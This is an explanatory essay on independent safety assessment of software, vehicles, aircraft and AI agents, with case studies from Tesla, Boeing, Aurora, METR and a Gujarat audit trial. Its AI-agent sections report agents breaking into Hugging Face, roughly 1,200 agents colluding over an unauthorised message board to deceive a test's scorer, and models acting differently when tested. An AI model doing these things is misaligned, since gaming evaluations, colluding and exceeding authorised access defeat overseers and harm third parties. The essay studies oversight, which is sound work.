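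Around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent. It had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that fixed the algorithms, so the six programs hardly differed in design. The 27 students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked from six pages that left the design open. Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would help. In an experiment with eight programs, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as the programmers.

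Some of the criticism was fair. The programs were only a few hundred lines long and were written by students to solve a single problem. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not apply to other programs. But a NASA group under David Eckhardt also found that separately written programs did not fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports the group's tests of 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group, and its development method was close to the one the critics recommended. Separate versions were again useful, since voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

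The question has become practical again because language models can write programs cheaply. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with generating many programs from the same specification. If one model writes them all, the programs have even more in common than the students' programs did. The same concern applies if a developer and an assessor ask the same model for a list of hazards.

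### Hazards that both miss

The assessor may tend to miss the same hazards as the developer. If each misses 10% of hazards and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of hazards. If the assessor misses half of what the developer missed, both miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. For a vehicle with 200 hazards, that is 10 undiscovered hazards instead of 2.

The assessor may be equally competent in both cases and could find 180 of the 200 hazards in each. Only the overlap with the developer's mistakes would differ. Even a better assessor, who found 190, would leave the same 10 undiscovered if the developer had missed them too. An assessor whose mistakes differ from the developer's can therefore be more useful than one who makes fewer mistakes.

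The overlap is also hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the hazards that both missed. Engineers sometimes estimate the total number of faults from two separate searches with a method that biologists use to count animals. They multiply the two counts and divide by the number that both searches found:

| | Independent mistakes | Half of the developer's misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the developer | 180 | 180 |
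| Found by the assessor | 180 | 180 |
| Found by both | 162 | 170 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 191 |
| Found by at least one | 198 | 190 |
| Estimated number still undiscovered | 2 | About 1 |
| True number still undiscovered | 2 | 10 |

The method assumes that the two hazard lists were made independently. If they agree closely, both may be nearly complete, or the people who wrote them may have thought alike. In the second case, the method makes the lists look more complete than they are.

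One way to measure the overlap is to plant known hazards in the design documents and count how many each side finds, but this covers only hazards that the person planting them could imagine. An assessor also cannot assume that the overlap is small. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli found that the subjective arguments that separate programs fail independently were too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom.

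### The case against maximum independence

An outside assessor starts with less knowledge of the system than the developer's engineers. The engineers may remember that they rewrote the brake controller in a hurry, but the assessor has to discover this from the records. IEEE therefore accepts internal checking where nobody has specified the degree of independence and staff knowledge matters more than objectivity.

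NASA keeps assessors and developers in separate organisations but has their engineers talk to each other. The plan for each project covers technical exchanges between the two groups, and the assessors review earlier projects for relevant work. NASA also reports that independent assessors found problems in the software of the shuttle and the space station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. It credits new tools and fresh viewpoints for these findings. This is NASA's account of its own programme, but the shuttle errors in the National Research Council's review also support it.

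An assessor can also get involved too late. If the assessor first sees the example vehicle when it is ready for sale, moving a badly placed sensor may mean redesigning the bodywork. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, note that some regulators stay out of projects to avoid favouring a particular solution, which can leave gaps in their knowledge of the technology. Britain's railway regulator instead gets involved early to understand an autonomous system's goals and requirements. Norway's maritime authority has joined several projects on autonomous ships. NASA's assessors must start no later than the review of the system's requirements.

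Early involvement can compromise an assessor's independence. For example, an assessor who recommends where to place a sensor will later have to judge that recommendation. The assessor can reduce this risk by explaining what is wrong and leaving the solution to the developer, or by having someone else judge the final design.

Assessors may also have difficulty getting access, because a developer may treat the internal signals of its software as a business secret. Haugen points out that classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and check compliance, can make access a condition of certification. They could also standardise the interface so that any outside assessor's software could connect to it. For its own projects, NASA settles the assessor's rights to proprietary information in the project plan, before the analysis begins.

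Access to a running system is harder to grant, because an outsider's monitor might interfere with the controls and make the supplier's responsibility for safety less clear. The developer may then have to build the monitor and have an outsider check it, as Haugen wants for such software.

Finally, independence costs money. The shuttle's independent contract cost only about 3% of what NASA spent on the flight software, but a small company might struggle to pay a second team that needs its own tools and months to learn the system. NASA's central programme sometimes cannot afford independent checking for a project that qualifies, and the project then has to pay for the work itself or obtain a formal waiver. A developer with limited money could use outside assessors for the hazard analysis and the braking function, and let colleagues check the rest.

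On the whole, these objections support early access and regular contact more than they support leaving the checking to the developer. But an assessor who attends the developers' meetings for two years may come to share their assumptions, which is another reason for the assessor to list the hazards independently before reading the developer's list.

### What a learning system requires

Technical independence matters most for a learning system, and it has to cover data, simulators and assumptions as well as people. Managerial and financial independence protect the assessor's findings, but an assessor who relies on the developer's data may never discover a problem in the system.

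Suppose the developer's simulator cuts the example vehicle's sensing range to 60 m in rain but doesn't reduce its braking force. At 20 m/s, the developer calculates a stopping distance of 43.3 m, which is within the sensing range. An assessor from another company, with its own budget and complete freedom to publish, runs the same simulator and also gets 43.3 m. On a real wet road, the vehicle needs 76.7 m to stop. The assessor's result adds almost no evidence of safety because it relies on the same faulty simulator. A single braking test on a wet track would have exposed the error.

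Shared data can hide a weakness in the same way. If the developer's images include hardly any people under umbrellas, the detector may never learn to recognise them, and a test set drawn from the same images will not reveal this. If an assessor trains a second detector on those images for comparison, it may have the same weakness. Shared labels can also hide mistakes. If the developer's labellers did not count a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, a detector that misses that person will be scored as correct in both training and testing.

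Assumptions can also enter through the software that generates test cases. Haugen gives the example of an autonomous ship that has to avoid canoes. A test generator needs a realistic top speed for a canoe, and someone might choose about 11 knots, based on the 200-metre world record. But a canoe with several paddlers might go faster. If the developer and the assessor both use the 11-knot limit, neither will test the ship against a faster canoe.

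To avoid these problems, an assessor must do more than watch the developer's tests. Haugen, following IEEE 1012, counts an organisation as an independent verifier only if it writes the test procedures, runs the tests, uses its own tools and follows up the failures. An organisation that only witnesses tests or reviews their results is useful but produces no evidence of its own.

The assessor doesn't need to duplicate the developer's data set. As with stopping tests on a track, if the system misses nobody in 300 separate recorded encounters with people under umbrellas, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in similar conditions. The assessor should choose the places and times itself, use its own labellers and keep the recordings secret so that the developer cannot train on them.

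Complete separation between the developer and the assessor is probably impossible. They may have learned from the same textbooks, use the same public images and buy sensors from the same supplier. The assessor's report should therefore list what the two have in common. If the assessor can duplicate only one thing, it should collect its own measurements on roads and test tracks, because these can reveal mistakes in the simulator and the assumptions as well as in the detector.

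## Who assesses autonomous systems today?

In the United States, the maker of the example vehicle could put it on sale without any outsider checking the stopping claim. In Europe, a public authority would have to approve the vehicle first. Aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the approval work on the regulator's behalf, some developers hire outside auditors, and armed forces have government test teams. The five models compare as follows:

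| Model | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor may see | Can it stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer self-certification | The developer | The developer | Everything | Only if the developer's managers agree |
| Government approval | The law, though the developer may have a choice of authorities | Usually the developer, through fees | What the law requires and the developer submits | Yes, before sale |
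| Delegated approval | The developer proposes employees and the regulator authorises them | The developer | Nearly everything | Formally yes, but the assessor works for the developer |
| Commissioned audit | The developer | The developer | What the contract allows | No |
| Government test team | The government | The government | What the purchase contract allows | It can advise the buyer to refuse the system |

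### Self-certification in the United States

Since 1966, American law has let manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA tests some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls. None of the standards covers whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Nobody in the United States approves driver-assistance software in advance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. Some states, including California, require a permit for driverless vehicles.

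The developer knows the system better than any outsider, and the threat of recalls and lawsuits gives it reasons to be careful. Waymo achieved its 82% reduction in injury crashes under these rules, so they don't prevent a developer from building a safe vehicle. But they also allowed Cruise onto the road, and California and Cruise addressed the danger only after a collision in October 2023 revealed it. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, and Cruise recalled its software the following month.

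A regulator that learns from collisions needs informative reports, and outside researchers need access to them. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Tesla cars that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla reported to the regulator that a driver-assistance system was engaged in each car. But in the public versions of its reports, it blacked out the crash description, the software version and the entry on the system's operating area as confidential business information. Researchers cannot tell from the public reports whether the software stopped the cars, or whether a later version still does so.

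### Government approval: Tesla in Europe

Tesla had to get permission for its driving software in Europe. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains legally responsible, so the car is not fully autonomous. A manufacturer can apply to the vehicle authority of any EU country. Tesla chose the Dutch authority, the RDW, which approved the software in April 2026 after 18 months of testing.

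At first the approval covered only the Netherlands, because some of the software's features go beyond existing rules. Other countries may recognise it, and about a dozen have, according to RTTNews' *EU Delays Vote On Tesla's Assisted Driving System To December 15* (2026). EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The authority also tests every update before Tesla installs it and can refuse it, which guards against the side effects of retraining.

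Other governments objected to a feature the Dutch had accepted, which let drivers set the software to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden's Transport Administration opposed EU approval unless Tesla removed this option, and France raised similar concerns. Tesla reached a compromise with Germany, and in November the RDW approved reducing the margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowers the highest speed a driver can choose from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. With the example vehicle's brakes and reaction time, the stopping distance would fall from 46.6 m to 27.1 m. After pressure from Germany's transport ministry, Tesla also dropped the name Full Self-Driving in Europe and now calls the software Tesla Assisted Driving.

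The public cannot judge the original Dutch decision because the RDW kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee could, behind closed doors, permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe based on one national approval.

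In June the Dutch authority reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the software "without any relevant incidents". At the American death rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause an average of 0.16 deaths over this distance, so a fleet without the software would probably have had none either. The authority did not explain in its statement which incidents it considered relevant.

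Seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's own evidence for Reuters, and none found proof that its driving software saves lives, according to Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*. Tesla had compared at most a few hundred thousand miles driven by its engineers with the software on with hundreds of millions of miles in owners' cars. The engineers' mileage was too small to yield a crash rate, so Tesla compared measures such as hard braking and horn use. The researchers considered horn use a poor sign of danger. In its American statistics, Tesla counted crashes with the software on only if they set off an airbag, but compared them with all crashes that required a tow truck. This made the software look safer than a like-for-like comparison would have.

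Reuters also found signs of financial pressure. Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of the RDW's work, and the RDW proposed a less thorough review, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*. The RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. But an authority that charges fees and competes with 26 others for applications may be less independent than its legal powers suggest.

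The committee discussed the software in June and October without voting. The European Commission now wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. As of 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for a vote. Denmark's road authority says that if the committee rejects the software, the Dutch approval and every national approval based on it will lapse after six months. So far, the review by several governments has caught a speeding problem that the first assessor let through, but has not produced public evidence that the software is safe.

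### Government approval: Britain's draft principles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport will decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely on roads in Great Britain. On 17 June 2026 the government published draft principles for this decision. The National Law Review explains that a vehicle would have to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and that automated vehicles would have to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

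Under the draft, a developer that compares its vehicle with people must use data about unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding drivers in similar places. This is a higher standard than the human average in Waymo's comparisons. Such data will be hard to find. Police may record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but hardly anyone records how many miles sober, attentive people drive without crashing.

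The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, taking particular care around vulnerable people, and operating only within the vehicle's design limits. Another principle requires the vehicle to adapt to the weather and keep safe margins. The example vehicle would violate it by driving at 20 m/s in heavy rain, because it could not stop within its sensing range. The draft sets no numerical targets, so the assessor would have to translate "safe margins" into something like the stopping constraint.

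The trade association techUK supports this choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but also wants more guidance and a flexible application of the principles. A general principle can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, but a developer and an assessor can disagree about whether a vehicle meets it. Parliament must still approve the final version, so the British system has no record yet of dangers caught or missed. The government plans another consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year.

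### Delegated approval: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and have easy access to its documents, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

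The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, false readings from a single sensor triggered a flight-control function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing had expanded MCAS so that it could move the tail further and act at lower speeds. A 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key engineers responsible for approving the safety assessment did not.

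A September 2020 report by the House of Representatives transportation committee describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

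These representatives could refuse approval and had access that outside assessors often lack, but they did not have managerial independence. Delegation had not always failed in this way, since American airlines built an excellent safety record over decades in which the FAA relied on it. But delegation works only if employees can report bad news about their employer without fear.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who do certification work on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with that work. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to it.

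An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. For example, managers could still influence the representatives' pay. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to do this again for some aircraft, in alternate weeks.

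### A commissioned audit: Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, an American company that operates driverless trucks, hired the engineering firm Edge Case in early 2026 to audit its safety case. The audit took three months. Edge Case reports that it reviewed the structure of the whole safety case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It compared them with federal guidance and with standards such as UL 4600 and ISO 26262, and concluded that the safety case was well structured, substantially in line with good practice and up to date.

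An auditor who checks a random sample of claims is likely to find widespread carelessness but to miss a single serious mistake. Suppose the example vehicle's safety case contains 500 claims and an auditor checks 50 at random. If 25 claims are wrong, the auditor has a 93% chance of finding at least one. If the only wrong claim is that the vehicle can stop within its sensing range in heavy rain, the chance of finding it is 10%. An auditor can improve the odds by starting with the claims that would be most dangerous if wrong, but has to know which these are.

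Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case says he does not help select projects and does not review or influence its reports, but he still helps oversee the auditor's management. NASA's rule against perceived conflicts of interest would probably exclude such an assessor.

TruckNews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* relays the companies' claim that this was one of the first comprehensive outside reviews of a whole safety case. American law doesn't require such a review, so Aurora accepted more scrutiny than it had to. However, outsiders cannot tell from the announcement what weaknesses, if any, the auditors found. The announcement describes a review of Aurora's evidence rather than new tests. Aurora already had driverless trucks on the road when the audit began.

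### Government test teams in defence

An armed force that buys an autonomous system will also use it, so it has a strong interest in finding any faults beforehand. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises independent government teams on how to find faults in military systems that act in the physical world. It does not cover commercial systems with no military purpose.

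The Department of Defense expects these teams to face many of the same problems as civilian assessors, such as untestable requirements and opaque learning components. Removing the human operator also shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers.

The guidebook recommends most of the methods civilian assessors use, including safety cases, formal proof, runtime monitors, STPA and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. It also recommends starting tests with early simulations and continuing them after the military accepts the system. The department recommends certifying systems for particular tasks, which resembles the staged licences Tate and colleagues proposed.

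The guidebook is only advice, and the power to reject a system comes from other rules. For instance, a major weapons programme generally cannot go beyond limited production until the Pentagon's operational test office has reported on it. The government funds that office, but public funding can be as insecure as a developer's. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered a cut of about half the office's staff.

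Few results of military tests on autonomous systems are public, so it is hard to judge what errors the testers have caught. NASA's independent contractors found serious errors in the space shuttle's software, which is better evidence that government-funded checking works.

### Testing AI agents before release

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to write and run programs or search the web. Users can give it almost any task on a computer, so its operational design domain is much harder to define than a vehicle's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American nonprofit, test such models for dangerous abilities. Both depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and neither can stop a release.

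In a survey reply published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that the British and American government institutes, METR and other outside laboratories helped test its models for key risks. Outside assessors received early versions of the o3 model as well as the one OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also described outside tests of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computers.

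METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, most of them done in partnership with the developer. METR assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, which is possible because anyone can download these models.

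Such tests do find problems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But a test of the release version can miss earlier problems. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

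### The system and the company's procedures

Apollo Research also objects that the risk depends on the company as well as the model. An assessor who examines the system might check whether an agent can escape from its test environment. An assessor who examines procedures would ask whether the company monitors all its agents, who reads the alerts and who can shut an agent down. For the example vehicle, the first assessor might test braking on a wet track, and the second might check that the company investigates every emergency stop.

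In early 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the results. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies.

METR has also assessed a company's written argument. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's published risk report on what could happen if its models automated research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text to reflect the changes described in METR's updated review. Reviewing an argument can expose weak reasoning, but it tests the model only as far as the argument's evidence does.

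The object of an assessment determines what it can overlook:

| Assessment | What the assessor examined | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch approval of Tesla's software | The system and its updates | Drivers who misuse it in ways the tests left out |
| Edge Case's audit of Aurora | The safety case and a sample of its evidence | A wrong claim outside the sample |
| Tests of an AI model before release | The model's abilities and behaviour | Earlier incidents inside the company |
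| METR's study of four AI companies | Agents in internal use and the controls on them | Problems that began after March 2026 |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | One written argument | Facts that the argument left out |

Good results for one object of assessment are weak evidence about another. A company could have thorough procedures and still release a model with a dangerous flaw. A model could also pass every test and then cause harm because nobody at the company was monitoring it.

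### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had used an unauthorised message board and worked together for days to deceive the software that scored the test.

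OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although its agents' unauthorised activity had gone on for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often wrong and too readily accepted explanations from the agents under investigation.

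OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. METR's outside investigation gave the public the most detailed account of the attack, but for most of the period the public had only OpenAI's report. METR disclosed the period it had covered and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR had already called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Government investigators can demand evidence from the manufacturer after a plane crash, whereas METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate.

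In a separate review that ended on 11 August, METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could follow a model through training, question staff and look at monitoring records, instead of receiving only a finished model.

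On 15 October, Anthropic announced the first results of its pledge in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted content.

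OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different task:

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
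| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models and try to make them misbehave | Anthropic pays for the work and is a business partner |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own checks missed | Covers one large training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI decides which staff it can interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
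| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI has not kept its pledge. The evaluators' own descriptions support him. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have six weeks and writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides on requests for further access.

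Transluce also negotiated some protections. It takes no payment, and it will publish a list of what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Six people from Apollo Research will stay for four months. Apollo can likewise explain its limits in public, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.

Interviews with employees are a particular point of dispute. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who knows about a hurried repair may not want to discuss it if OpenAI is involved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such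 assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

Anthropic's arrangements also have weaknesses, since it chooses its evaluators and pays Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. By this standard, METR is a better choice than Accenture because it accepts no payment for its assessments.

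Most embedded evaluators have only just started, so it is too early to know what they will catch. Because access alone will not make their reports useful, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public reports. This would make assessing AI agents more like assessing a vehicle's safety case.

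### From voluntary pledges to legal duties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI presented its November programme partly as a way to honour the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it or gives its auditor too little access faces no legal penalty.

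Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. Developers then won't be allowed to skip an audit in a bad year, but the value of each audit will still depend on the auditor's access and freedom to report.

A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. For 2025, METR lists assessments of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February), o3 and o4-mini (April), GPT-5 (August) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November). One audit that year could have examined how OpenAI decided whether a model was safe to release, but each model would still have needed its own tests.

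## Who should check the assessor?

Developers need an outside assessor because they make mistakes and have an interest in a good result. But the assessor also makes mistakes, and may want the developer's business next year. The same doubts apply to a second assessor who checks the first, and to any assessor above that. Each higher level also knows less about the system. The assessor may spend months with it, while a body that supervises fifty assessors might spend only a few days a year with each assessor.

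No institution can end this regress by finding someone beyond suspicion, so most of them try to make careless work a bad bargain. Suppose an assessor saves an amount s by skipping a test, someone else repeats the test with probability q, and an assessor who is caught loses an amount L. Skipping the test doesn't pay if

q × L > s

If a wet-track braking test costs $20,000 and the chance that it will be repeated is 20%, the assessor must stand to lose more than $100,000 to be deterred from skipping it. If the chance is 1%, the loss must exceed $2 million. This calculation applies to deliberate shortcuts, not to an honest assessor who overlooks the same hazards as the developer.

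### Ways to expose a bad assessment

| Method | Who stands above the assessor | What could expose a bad assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, usually a national one | Visits, and comparisons with other laboratories |
| Peer review | Another assessor | A competitor who reads the working papers |
| Government register | A government agency | Complaints that lead to an investigation |
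| Repeat audits of a sample | The regulator, or a laboratory it hires | A second measurement that disagrees with the first |
| Publication | Anyone able to follow the report | Errors in the argument, or later events that contradict it |
| Liability | A court | Documents that come out in a lawsuit |
| Accident investigation | A public investigator | Wreckage, logs and interviews |

Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. The international standards for it begin with ISO/IEC 17000, which defines the vocabulary. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products. A laboratory that measures the example vehicle's braking distance could apply under ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation body would read the laboratory's procedures, watch its staff at work and compare its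 results with those of other laboratories. It would return for further visits, with a full reassessment at least every five years.

The accreditation body must itself meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate it. The checking therefore ends with national bodies that evaluate each other. They could all share a mistaken idea of what a good test looks like, but they have no stake in any particular vehicle. Accreditation also covers only named activities, so a laboratory's accreditation for braking tests is not evidence that it can judge a pedestrian detector.

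Peer review brings in someone who understands the work, but reviewers may go easy on a firm that will one day review them. American accounting firms used to check one another this way. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around December 2001, when Andersen's audit client Enron collapsed. The following year Congress put the auditors of public companies under an outside oversight board.

Liability and accident investigation usually apply only after someone has been hurt. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had regularly audited its quality system. A Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021. Likewise, investigators did not learn what Boeing's own approval staff had known until after the two 737 MAX crashes.

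### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on assessors' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules included several of the usual safeguards: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, everyone involved considered the reports unreliable, and the regulator barely looked at them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit,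 but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
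- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which plants would get a visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. The auditors' readings were bunched between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

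| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often audits than back-checks showed a pass, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules thus removed about 80% of the false passes. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules.

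About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For organic matter, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment after leaving the site, where the legal limit was 30. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

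The trial introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor assigned by the regulator. If plants choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts customers, even with some back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

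The evidence about the accuracy pay is weaker. Just as it began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules and stayed level at plants under the old rules. But pay differed by at most 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the roughly 26,000 an auditor would have saved by measuring nothing, so auditors probably also feared losing future work or their certificates.

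### How far the result carries over

In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Far fewer organisations can assess a driverless vehicle or an advanced AI agent. If only three can, and one has already worked for the developer, the random draw is between the other two. The regulator would also hesitate to strike off one of only three assessors, which makes the threatened loss L less credible.

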